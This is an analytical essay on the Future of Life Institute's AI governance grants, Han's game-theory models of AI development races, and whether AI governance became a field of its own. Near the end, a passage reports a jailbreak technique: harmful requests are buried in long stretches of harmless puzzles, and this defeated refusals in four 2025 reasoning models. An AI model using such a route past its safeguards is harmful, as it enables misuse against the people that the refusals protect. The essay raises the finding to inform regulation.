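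Punishment reduced recklessness in the dilemma zone even when it slowed the punisher as much as the victim. In most games about cooperation, punishment works only if it does little harm to the punisher. If punishers can bring both sides to a complete stop, the upper threshold falls to 1 − 1/*s* and the dilemma zone disappears. But punishment that slowed the victim a lot and the punisher only a little also suppressed risk-taking in the innovation zone, where risk-taking made everyone better off.

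Rewards didn't have this side effect. If a reward adds *g* to a rival's speed and costs the rewarder *k*, rewarders prevail over reckless developers when the risk exceeds 1 − (1 + *g* − *k*)/(3*s*). With *g* = 3 and *k* = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But careful developers who accept rewards and give none earn more than rewarders do, so the population cycles from careful developers to reckless ones, then to rewarders, and back to careful developers. Rewards reduce recklessness but don't eliminate it, and for most values the team tried, punishment reduced it at least as much.

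Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when people can tell early that it is dangerous, as with new aircraft or medical products.

### Voluntary commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed an approach that does not require knowing the risk. Before the race, developers can pledge to follow the safety rules. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and only those who break a pledge face punishment. Developers may also refuse to pledge and openly ignore the rules.

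The figures from the table, still counting only the prize, show why this works. Suppose a pledger follows the rules with other pledgers and skips them with anyone who refuses to pledge. At a risk of 0.6, two pledgers earn 50 each, while any pair that includes a refuser skips the rules and earns 30 each. A pledger never does worse than a refuser and sometimes does better, so pledging spreads. At a risk of 0.2, two pledgers still earn 50 each, but any pair that includes a refuser earns 60 each, so refusing spreads. In both cases developers end up with the behaviour that earns the group the most, and no regulator has to measure the risk.

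Pledges also give players a reason to cheat. At a risk of 0.6, a player who makes the pledge and breaks it earns 60 from an honest partner. Some cheats survived in the simulations when punishment was weak. The results were similar whether the partner or an outside body, such as the European Union, did the punishing. The team also compared safety pledges with the Windfall Clause, a proposal that companies promise in advance to share enormous AI profits with society. They thought the clause would need extensive new legal infrastructure, whereas ordinary contracts could enforce a safety pledge.

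This is probably the project's most useful result, but it covers only two developers at a time. If ten companies are racing and a pledge holds only when all ten agree, one refusal releases the other nine. The team expected its conclusions to carry over to larger groups but left commitments among many developers to later work.

### Unequal developers

In these models, every developer is equally likely to meet every other, but some real companies compete in many markets and others in only one. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) placed developers in networks where each raced only against its neighbours. Putting them on a grid with four neighbours each changed almost nothing. In scale-free networks, where most developers have a few connections and a handful have many, there was less recklessness in nearly every setting.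 The range of conditions in which short races need regulation shrank but didn't disappear, and long races hardly needed any encouragement of risk-taking.

Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that a regulator could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of developers. That is encouraging, because a few well-connected companies are easier to supervise than hundreds. But developers in this model differ only in how many rivals they have, not in speed, costs or risk, so it can't show what happens when one company is far richer than the others.

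### How far to trust the thresholds

A regulator would have to measure the risk beforehand to know which zone a race is in, and nobody can do that. Han's team raised this objection itself, citing the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can't predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, by which time it is hard to control. In response, the team proposes rewards and voluntary commitments, which are a good answer as long as the parties can see who has pledged and who has cheated.

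The quantities also don't describe any real company. Han and colleagues reply that theory is necessary because hardly any data on the race exist, and that only *s* and *p* matter in a short race with a large prize. That leaves fewer quantities to estimate, but the results depend heavily on *s*. If Dafoe's guesses for the extra cost of safety, 10% to 1,000%, translate into equal amounts of extra time, *s* lies between 1.1 and 11, and the lower threshold between 0.09 and 0.91. An official could use the model to see which facts matter but not to decide whether a particular race needs regulating.

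The lower threshold also depends on how the team counts earnings. Two reckless developers share the same prize as two careful ones but get it sooner. They do better because the team averages earnings over the number of steps, which makes sense if the winners can go straight on to another race. If there is only one race and developers care about their total winnings, recklessness never benefits the group. The lower threshold is then zero, the upper one is 2/3 whatever the speed, and the innovation zone vanishes. A single race seems a more natural assumption for AGI, the subject of FLI's 2018 call. So the argument that regulation can do harm in a short race is weaker for AGI than for something like better translation software.

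The model's "social welfare" also includes only the developers. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster hurts the rival too and found the same thresholds for short races, since a careful developer who has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. If each disaster harmed people outside the race as much as it harmed the developer, the lower threshold for *s* = 1.5 would fall from 0.33 to 0.17. Outsiders may also gain from faster progress, which would raise it. But FLI was worried about catastrophes for everyone, while in the rewards paper Han and colleagues describe the risk from AI as falling more on individual developers and users.

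A last objection is that real developers have more than two or three options. They can take some precautions and omit others, or speed up when a rival gets close. Han's team replied that it meant the model as a baseline for others to extend. The team also listed these options as future work, along with the effect of race rhetoric, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about.

### Work since 2025

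Some of that work has now been published. Domingos and Han modeled the race as a two-player game between companies, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (below) uses the same rules. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race takes nine rounds on average. Every unsafe choice raises the probability that the company loses everything at the end.

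*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players were much more likely to skip safety if their rival had just done so. Unsafe choices were less common when the risk of disaster was higher, as the theory predicts, but the paper's regressions could not distinguish this effect from zero. The experiment partly contradicts the theory, under which the level of risk determines how players behave in short races and copying a rival doesn't matter. In response, the researchers fitted a model with four rules, two of which depend on what the rival does.

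*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models play it. According to its full title, the models show "extreme policies" compared with people, which is a reason not to substitute them for human players.

Other papers add people the race model leaves out. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), users, developers, regulators and commentators respond to one another. The researchers had found earlier that regulation works only if users base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators are. To give users that information, the new model includes media that can investigate either developers or regulators. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation* (2025) has language models play users, developers and regulators. *Trust or Check* (2026) defines trust as checking less often, and warns that incentives on both sides can let AI companies shift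 more and more risk onto their users.

FLI later supported a workshop at Teesside in 2025 on modelling AI governance, according to *Adeela Bashir*, its profile of a researcher who took part.

### Who uses the models

When FLI announced the award, Han told Conn that the project could lead to advice for policymakers on when to regulate. The papers do contain such advice, but the models' clearest uses are in research. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a theoretical study of audits in AI governance, cites the 2019 race model and several later papers by Han and his co-authors on trust, regulation and auditing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model alongside Dafoe's research agenda.

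Other theorists have used different games. Models of generative AI often have one company move first and the others respond. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, players choose from many levels of investment in safety, whereas Han's race offers an all-or-nothing choice. Its main finding is that weak regulation can make matters worse. Han's team had warned about the opposite mistake, imposing strict rules where the risk is low.

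## What the grants have in common, and whether the work would have been done without them

Han's team built the models it had promised and named FLI's grant in its main papers, so it is easy to see what the grant paid for. This is harder to see for most of the 13 governance and strategy grants. The last two grants in the table date from 2018 and the rest from 2015.

| Lead researcher | Team before the grant | What the team delivered | Other or later funding | Use by others |
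|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Two existing institutes | Papers and workshops, but hardly any comparison of policies | Open Philanthropy, £1.6 million (2017) and £13.3 million (2018) to FHI | Cambridge researchers advised the European Commission's experts, using a report the grant may have supported |
| Grace | Existing project | A survey that she hadn't promised, beside the work she had | Open Philanthropy also supported the survey | Forecasters, campaigners, Dafoe's proposal |
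| Baum | Existing institute | A fault tree without the promised estimates | None known | Little sign of any |
| Cotton-Barratt | Existing researcher | Informal models by mid-2016 | None known | Later papers extend his model from before the grant |
| Roff | Existing researcher and campaign group | Everything promised | Canada's defence department, for a later paper | Delegates to the UN weapons talks |
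| Asaro | Existing researcher | A diagnosis and some applications, but no book | None known | Little sign of any |
| Wooldridge | Three Oxford academics | A book on how to write a code, but no code | None known | Little sign of any |
| Wallach | Existing institute | Workshops and recommendations | None known | Mainly Wallach's own later proposals |
| Webb | One doctoral student | No published theory | None known | None known |
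| Vardi | Existing association | The summit, a year late | 12 other sponsors | Little sign of any |
| Wellman | Existing research group | Market simulations, but no study of how panics spread | National Science Foundation | A US Senate committee |
| Dafoe | Existing team | Work on all four topics, least on verification | Open Philanthropy and others | Policymakers and AI companies |
| Han | Existing researchers | The models promised | FLI, for a workshop in 2025 | Other theorists |

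Only the center grant was meant to create an organisation, and FHI and CSER used it to expand what they already had. The other twelve grants mostly paid for more work by people who had already chosen their subject.

Many of the projects stopped before estimating risks or choosing between policies. Baum's fault tree had no probabilities, Asaro criticised liability rules without choosing one, and the Oxford centre hardly used its criteria to compare policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Cotton-Barratt reported in mid-2016 that his model should also separate futures in which one actor gains a decisive advantage through AI from those in which nobody does. That makes the model more realistic but adds another quantity to estimate.

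These researchers finished the conceptual work but not the analysis that an official or a funder would need to choose between options, partly because their budgets were small. That analysis was also harder, because it required numerical estimates for unprecedented events or predictions of how governments and companies would react, and nobody had a good method for producing either.

The teams whose projects went well could finish their product with methods they already knew. Roff coded data on weapons from public sources, Grace's team sent out a questionnaire, and Han applied established mathematics to a new game. Roff also had users waiting for her results at the UN talks. Vardi delivered his summit too, but without the policymakers on its programme.

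Grant size was a poor predictor of how well known the work became. The center grant was 30 times the size of Grace's, but her survey, which also had other supporters, became better known than any policy paper the center reported to FLI.

FLI still had reason to fund projects unlike Roff's. Her database records which functions weapons have, while FLI asked the centre which policies for advanced AI are best. A funder that only supports products a small team can certainly finish will never pay anyone to work on the centre's question.

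### Open Philanthropy's review

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so a grant to a successful project can have little impact. If a funder gives ten projects $100,000 each, and each had a 60% chance of going ahead on other money, then on average the funder has paid $1 million for four extra projects, or $250,000 for each.

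The second funder of the 2015 round tried to judge this after a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) relies mainly on the views of Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, and Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. FLI staff read the text before publication. The reviewers picked out these groups:

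- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and seemed unlikely to have happened without FLI's call.
- Six were about policy and strategy. The reviewers thought it somewhat likely that at least some of these would have happened anyway, and unlikely that Open Philanthropy would have wanted to fund them directly.
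- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without FLI.
- Two were the education awards. Open Philanthropy had since made its own grants to both recipients.

If no project belongs to two groups, the groups cover 29 of the 37 grants. The reviewers had low confidence in what they wrote about the nine promising projects and the six policy projects, because they had not evaluated any in depth.

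The reviewers doubted both that the six policy projects were worth funding and that they needed FLI's money to happen. These are separate judgements, because a project can be worth funding and still be certain to happen without the funder. The reviewers credited FLI with making a difference mainly in the group of nine, which were presumably mostly technical because the policy projects were grouped separately.

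The reviewers avoided naming projects, to protect reputations, so nobody outside can be sure which six they meant. Neither the narrow count of 2015 governance grants, which is four, nor the wide count, which is eleven, matches. The six probably came mainly from the grants on weapons, liability, ethics codes and the economy. In 2015 GiveWell had named general forecasting as one of the directions Open Philanthropy found particularly promising, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million to Bostrom's institute. It would be odd if the same staff had thought neither Grace's forecasting nor Bostrom's centre worth supporting. Those two and Cotton-Barratt's project fit better among the eight in effective altruism. The sorting hardly matters for counterfactual impact, because the reviewers thought work in both groups might well have gone ahead without the grants.

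There are two reasons to give the verdict less weight. First, it dates from April 2017. Roff had delivered everything by then, but Boddington's book, Vardi's summit and the Hastings Center's recommendations were still to come. Second, the reviewers worried about researchers who relabel their existing work as AI safety "rather than attempting to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability". That is a reasonable test for a computer scientist, but a lawyer who works out who should pay for a robot's mistakes solves no problem in AI control and may still be doing what the grant was for. The reviewers were not hostile to governance research in general, since Open Philanthropy was funding Dafoe within months.

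They also asked what Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 had changed. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to give, and six of those went fairly well. FLI might still have funded some of them by making other grants smaller. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less confident that they were worth his time.

### Small budgets, paid one year at a time

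The reviewers were surprised by how little many of the projects cost. These ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. Several governance grants were smaller. Over three years, Asaro's $116,974 comes to about $39,000 a year and Webb's $76,318 to about $25,000.

Sums like these can't support a full-time researcher. They can pay for a professor's summer, a part-time assistant or some travel while a university pays the salaries, so they suit people who already have a post and a research programme. This is probably one reason so few of the grants created a new team. It also makes it more likely that the work would have gone ahead in some form without the grants. But a funder that doesn't have to pay salaries can draw scholars into a subject cheaply, as FLI may have done with the two philosophers in Wooldridge's project.

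Musk's money arrived in equal yearly parts, so FLI paid for a three-year project with three consecutive one-year grants. The reviewers concluded from grantees' comments and Dewey's experience that multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan work and hiring and to get a university's approval. They called this a minor lesson. It probably was minor for a computer scientist with several other grants, but a policy group spends most of its money on salaries. If it wants to hire a researcher for three years, its university has to accept the risk that the second and third payments won't come.

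### 43 papers and 87 workshops

FLI told Open Philanthropy that the 2015 round had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Both counts are generous. FLI's publication list also has 43 entries, but some are working papers or preprints, and one is a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants.

Six of the 43 entries come from governance grants. Boddington wrote two, Bostrom's centre produced two (one of them technical), and Asaro's and Wellman's projects produced one each. Counting two more by Roman Yampolskiy, who presented research with Baum, raises the share to 19%. On the wide count, the governance projects had about 40% of the money. But the list is a selection that leaves out Barrett and Baum's fault tree and the papers Roff wrote for UN delegates, so it understates what these projects did. Papers are also a poor measure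 for someone like Roff, who was writing for diplomats.

The same page describes about 16 workshops run by grantees, four of them by governance projects. Most of the 87 must therefore be events where a grantee only appeared, such as two workshops on blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, at which Asaro spoke.

### The value of a public call

FLI's defenders can accept all of this and still think the round was worthwhile, because in their view a first call for proposals mainly changes what academics regard as a respectable subject.

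The argument is that a scholar who wants to study the risks of advanced AI needs colleagues, referees and deans to take the subject seriously. A public competition with expert review looks like any other scientific funding, so winning a grant makes the scholar's interest seem less eccentric to the university. Even unsuccessful applicants have spent weeks working out what they would study. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2016), about 300 researchers applied in 2015 for a total of $105 million, 15 times what the institute awarded. The institute also reports that Francesca Rossi, who led one of the winning projects and was president of the main international AI conference, said the programme filled a gap in international funding.

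Open Philanthropy had expected this effect from the start. Its staff regarded the call as the first to offer mainstream academics money for AI safety research. They were less troubled that some winners might have found funding elsewhere, because they also wanted applicants to feel encouraged. In 2017 Open Philanthropy still believed the round had made safety research look more legitimate and more necessary, though it was uncertain by how much. It thought its own contribution had added little, since FLI would have run the competition without it.

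The reviewers' examples all come from computer science. Jacob Steinhardt, a grantee, ran a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. The National Science Foundation added language similar to FLI's to one of its own calls after Stuart Russell, another grantee, argued for it. FLI's open letter deserves part of the credit for that change, because it was one reason the foundation's officer contacted Russell. The reviewers also suspected a link to a DARPA programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence. The letter, the Puerto Rico conference, Bostrom's bestseller and Musk's name all made the subject more respectable at about the same time, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the grants.

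The best testimony on the governance side comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) at Cambridge, who wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that Musk's programme had "helped massively boost this field". He was well placed to know, but his institute shared the center grant and he was writing on FLI's website.

Personal contacts are a more specific mechanism. One session at the Oxford centre's policy workshop, held with Open Philanthropy, was for thinking up ideas that major funders could support, and Open Philanthropy later became the largest funder of Dafoe's group. But the people involved had little need for an introduction. In 2015 GiveWell disclosed that one of its analysts had worked at FHI and another had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy had also made AI risk a priority in March 2015, before FLI chose any winners.

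The call probably did more for people outside this circle. In April 2016 Wallach's first workshop brought 25 people to the Hastings Center, including representatives of the engineering body IEEE, the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. For the second, the organisers deliberately invited some scientists who had not thought about the subject before. A private donor in effective altruism seems unlikely to have assembled the same group in 2016.

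### Other money, before and after

FLI's awards were the first of the period's large commitments to research on AI's long-term effects, but larger ones soon followed.

| Announced | Funder and recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2015 | FLI, to Oxford and Cambridge | $1.5 million (£1 million) | The joint AI policy centre |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI, to the ten other governance projects | about $1.2 million | Forecasting, law, ethics and economics |
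| 25 August 2015 | European Research Council, to Bostrom | €2 million | Decisions about catastrophic threats |
| 3 December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust, to Cambridge and partners | £10 million (about $15 million) | Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for ten years |
| 10 January 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million | Social effects of AI |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy, to FHI | £13.3 million | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
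| 25 July 2018 | FLI, to Dafoe and Han | $500,747 | Institutions for AGI and models of an AI race |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy, to Georgetown University | $55 million | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for five years |

The center grant was the largest of these awards until Bostrom won the European grant eight weeks later. According to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), the European grant was for finding a better guide to decisions than the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from an action that might cause serious harm even if the evidence is uncertain. The grant gave Bostrom a team, though it covered more than AI. The abstract, which the Future of Humanity Institute published, lists machine intelligence as one example alongside geoengineering and biotechnology.

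The Leverhulme Trust's gift was ten times the center grant and was spread over ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed the length because it would let talented people expect lasting careers in the subject. He expected about ten postdoctoral posts. CSER had developed the proposal, and Bostrom was to lead the Oxford branch. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom welcomed the Trust's support for a "fledgling field". The new centre adopted the agenda of FLI's Puerto Rico conference, which is some evidence of FLI's influence. But the grants themselves can have had little effect on the Trust's decision, since a bid involving four universities must have been well advanced by July.

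The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund had different interests. According to GeekWire, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network each gave $10 million, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and two smaller donors gave $1 million each. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) describes the aim as bringing the humanities and social sciences to AI. The first $7.6 million went mainly to work on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. These are problems of existing technology, not superintelligence. Roff, Asaro or Wellman might have got money from the fund, but only a year and a half after FLI had paid them.

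Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the largest award. Muehlhauser (2019) announced it that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, with Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, as the center's director. At $11 million a year, the center could spend the total of FLI's 13 governance grants every three and a half months. According to the center, its funding for 2019 to 2025 later passed $100 million, and it grew to more than 50 full-time staff.

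### Which projects needed the money

By the end of 2015, FHI had won the European grant and a part in the Leverhulme centre, so it would have grown without FLI. The center grant probably let it hire and hold workshops a little sooner. In July the University of Oxford announced that the grant would allow FHI to become the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. By December the Oxford Martin School already called it the largest, which suggests it had been close to that size before the money arrived.

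Dafoe had a team, a larger funder and a list of questions before his award. Wellman, Wallach and Asaro had each been working on their subjects for years. FLI's money may have helped them do more, or do it sooner, and it may also have freed other money. If the National Science Foundation would have paid for all of Wellman's market simulations, part of FLI's grant in effect paid for whatever his group did with the funds it saved, which a list of publications can't show.

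Tracking what the rejected applicants did next would be the best way to find out whether the work would have been done without the grants. If most of the rejected policy teams carried out their plans anyway, FLI's choice of winners made little difference to what research existed. Outsiders can't check this because GiveWell could not share the rejected proposals.

The evidence that FLI's money made a difference is strongest for three of the smaller awards. Roff collected a kind of data that UN diplomats had lacked, and Han's race models all came after the award. Grace's project, AI Impacts, had the least other funding. In July 2015 Grace reported that FHI had given it $8,700 to last until September, and that FLI's $49,310 would cover the following year. Together the two grants paid for one part-time researcher. The 2016 survey of researchers took place during the year FLI paid for. FHI employed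 three of the survey's five authors and might have run it alone, but without FLI's grant AI Impacts might not have lasted long enough to repeat it.

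## Whether AI governance became a field separate from technical safety

Even if most of the 2015 and 2018 projects would have gone ahead without FLI, together they may have helped turn a few scattered interests into a field. A separate field of AI governance should have a name that its members use, questions that technical researchers don't answer, its own institutions, careers for young researchers, places to publish, and funders who pay for it as a subject in its own right.

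### Names and questions

FLI filed its policy grants under "AI safety". By January 2022 the work had a name, though people disagreed about the adjective in front of it. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, mapped the part of the subject that attracts people worried about AI's very long-term effects. He described a range of work from abstract research to practical politics. One invented idea can illustrate the whole range:

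1. A strategy researcher concludes that competing developers will neglect safety unless they cooperate.
2. A tactics researcher notices that competition law may stop rivals from agreeing to slow down, and looks for a legal way to do it.
3. A policy specialist drafts the wording of an exemption.
4. An advocate persuades a minister to adopt it.
5. Civil servants apply it to a particular agreement.

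The first step depends on technical facts, such as how long safety work takes, but a better algorithm would not replace any of the five steps.

Matthijs Maas preferred to call the field "advanced AI governance". In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), he described it as "fairly young" and sorted its literature into work that clarifies the problem, identifies who could act on it and how, or proposes policies. He found more organised research on the problem than on concrete proposals. Many of FLI's 2015 grantees had likewise studied the problem without making concrete proposals.

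Maas also included the difficulty of technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, among the topics governance researchers need to understand. A short agreement between companies might be enough if alignment takes two years of extra work, but governments would need something like a treaty if it takes thirty. Governance researchers therefore need an estimate of how long alignment will take, but they don't have to solve it themselves.

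### Counting the papers

The boundary is much less clear in studies of the literature. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That definition would cover Asaro's work on liability and most of AI governance. The two philosophers point out that many safety researchers use the term more narrowly.

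Other researchers count technical work as part of governance. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 438 university papers and 255 company papers on the "safety and reliability" of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or 14% and 20% of their papers on generative AI. Credit for joint papers is divided in proportion to the writers' affiliations. The governance areas include alignment and model testing, where the companies' papers were concentrated. Companies consistently gave policy and governance a low priority. The 693 papers therefore do not measure governance research separately from technical safety.

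A better test would be whether governance researchers write mainly with one another. Co-authorship is a stronger sign of a community than citation, because a scholar may cite a paper only to attack it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses this method, but to compare AI safety with AI ethics. It includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, or 22% of the total. The other 78% had published only one paper in the collection, so paper counts exaggerate the number of specialists.

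### Institutions and careers

GovAI had five full-time researchers at the end of 2018. Three years later, Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance because of its very long-term importance. He named ten organisations where people did strategy research, and FLI governance grantees had been based at four of them (FHI, CSER, GovAI and Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute).

His guess of 60 counts people by their motives. A reader replied that very few staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Clarke had listed, thought in longtermist terms. An analyst who studies the chip supply chain to protect American security may do the same work as one who wants to prevent human extinction, but the 60 includes only the second. A count by type of work would have been much larger.

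By the time FHI closed in 2024, AI governance research no longer depended on the institute where much of it had started. GovAI was independent, Cambridge had its own researchers, and Oxford had set up the AI Governance Initiative.

Training has also become more formal. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how the early funders of AI safety had to choose people without the usual signs of competence, because there were no established university programmes or qualifications in the subject. In autumn 2025 seven doctoral students joined Oxford's technical AI governance programme, and in April 2026 the AI Governance Initiative invited applications for a course to teach social scientists about AI. A student can now specialise in AI governance at a major university, which was hardly possible when FLI held its first competition.

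### Places to publish

*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Justin Bullock and six colleagues, is the best evidence that academics recognise AI governance as a subject. Oxford University Press began publishing it online in 2022 and printed it in 2024. Its 49 chapters cover ethics, regulation, economics, public administration and international politics, and hardly any are about technical safety.

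People close to FLI's grants were prominent in the book, especially in its introductory section. Dafoe wrote the opening chapter, and the section's other four chapters are by authors from GovAI, FHI or the Cambridge centres, and by a senior adviser to the Hastings Center, where Wallach held his workshops. Three later chapters also have authors from these institutions or from FLI itself, which brings the total to eight of 49. Including Jeffrey Ding and Baobao Zhang, who had worked with Dafoe but gave other affiliations, raises it to ten, about a fifth of the book.

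There is now also a handbook on the global governance of AI. According to *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, some chapters explain existing arrangements and others judge them by ethical standards. Scholars can do both kinds of work without taking a view on superintelligence.

The part of the field closest to FLI's concerns still relies heavily on informal publication. Maas included web forums in his review and estimated that he had captured at most 70% of the work on many questions, partly because much of the important work was unpublished. Clarke's map was itself a forum post. Researchers can share ideas quickly this way, but they don't get referees from outside their own group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the same point about AI safety generally, whose researchers shed academia's "baggage" and perhaps lost some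 of its strengths.

### One source of money, two budgets

Open Philanthropy divided its AI risk grants into alignment and governance, and Luke Muehlhauser ran the governance side. Governance therefore had its own budget and grantmaker, but the same donors funded both areas. Campos and Schiff put the foundation's total spending on AI risk at $330 million by 2023, and report that it rapidly increased its governance grants after the release of ChatGPT. FLI also continued to fund governance work through its grant programmes in the 2020s.

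AI governance and technical safety shared more than donors from the beginning. In both FLI rounds, one panel chose the winners in policy and computer science, and FHI hosted researchers in both fields.

AI governance and technical safety can be separate fields even when the same donors fund both, just as a medical charity may fund both vaccine research and studies of why parents refuse vaccines. But sharing donors makes both fields depend on the same few decisions. If the main donor loses interest in AI risk, both lose their funding.

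### Technical AI governance

Governance researchers and computer scientists have since begun to work together on technical AI governance, which develops the tools people need to write rules for AI and check compliance with them. The Oxford initiative held a workshop on the subject at a leading machine learning conference in Vancouver in 2025. It accepted 64 of 80 submissions, so the organisers seem to have cared more about building a community than about being selective. Lucilla Sioli, head of the European Union's AI Office, was one of the invited speakers.

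Much of this work concerns computing power. In a 2024 report on computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and others argued that chips are promising to regulate because governments can detect and count them, and few companies make the most advanced ones. To illustrate how much an inspector could learn by counting chips, suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

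- A data centre with 10,000 chips does 10¹⁹ calculations a second, so it needs 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit.
- A data centre with 100,000 chips needs less than 12 days.

An inspector who visits every three months would arrive during any forbidden run at the smaller centre, but the larger one could finish several runs between visits. Even during a visit, the inspector would have to find out whether the chips were training one huge system or doing thousands of legal jobs, and whether other centres were sharing the work. Lawyers who write the limit into a treaty therefore need computer scientists to find a way to check it, preferably one that doesn't reveal a company's secrets.

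Dafoe's programme had produced least on verification. In 2025 Ben Harack, a doctoral researcher with the Oxford initiative, led a report on several possible international agreements and how states could verify them. That summer more than 55 experts discussed the same problem at a conference in New York. The initiative has also surveyed experts and held a public consultation, finding broad support for thresholds that trigger oversight of advanced AI but disagreement about whether computing power should be one of the triggers. Computing power is relatively easy to measure but may be a poor guide to what a system can do.

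Evaluations, tests of what an AI system can or will do, raise a similar problem. A regulator might require companies to show that their systems refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at the Oxford initiative, a governance institute, found a way to defeat such refusals in models that reason through a problem before answering. Burying harmful requests in long stretches of harmless puzzles worked at least 94% of the time on each of four 2025 models, made by Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. A company's system could therefore pass a simple refusal test even though a patient attacker could still misuse it, and the regulator needs to know this before writing the rule.

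These projects weaken the case that governance and technical safety are separate, but the two still differ in purpose. Someone who designs a method for checking a treaty starts from what states need to know about one another, while an alignment researcher starts from how a system behaves. The difference is less clear among the Oxford initiative's staff. Fazl Barez, for example, teaches a course on AI safety and alignment and supervises students in both technical safety and governance.

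### The older traditions

Another account traces AI governance to laws that predate FLI's grants. In 1995, twenty years before FLI's first call, European lawmakers required member states to give people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that rest solely on automated processing. They did this without any theory of superintelligence. The EU kept a version of the right in the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, for example, the applicant may be able to demand that a person look at the case.

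Relevant work in science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other, is older still. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that a technical design can settle political questions. The Collingridge dilemma, which Han's team used to explain why regulators struggle to measure risk in advance, dates from the same year.

Campos and Schiff trace AI ethics to engineering ethics, computing ethics and the ethics of robots. They describe it as a subfield with branches in philosophy, sociology, law-making and several other areas. They say that concern about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and algorithmic bias drove it from the 2000s to 2020. In December 2014, a month before FLI's Puerto Rico conference, computer scientists held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which later grew into a large annual conference. Official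 AI strategies now often include long sections on ethics. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in 2022.

FLI did fund some people from these traditions. Roff and Asaro worked on weapons, Webb and Vardi on jobs, and Asaro and Wallach had written about the ethics of machines long before FLI funded them. But none of the 13 governance grants was for research on algorithmic bias, the concern that did most to build the rest of AI ethics. FLI's calls offered little to scholars studying, for example, why a court's software treated black and white defendants differently, and the 2018 call would have required them to explain how their work related to AGI.

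FLI therefore matters mainly to the history of governing advanced AI and its catastrophic risks. The older traditions have a stronger claim to have shaped AI governance as a whole, which includes privacy, discrimination and the use of algorithms by public agencies. The Oxford handbook's chapters on fairness, privacy, audits, health care and social security belong to those traditions.

### Who chose the questions

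Some critics think a few wealthy donors decided which problems the newer field would study. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have formed one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where their ideas remain influential. In 2022 the community received large sums from the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried. His company went bankrupt that year and the fund closed, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong".

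Grace's surveys and Cotton-Barratt's models belong to this culture of forecasting, but Roff's work with a disarmament campaign and Vardi's summit fit it much less well.

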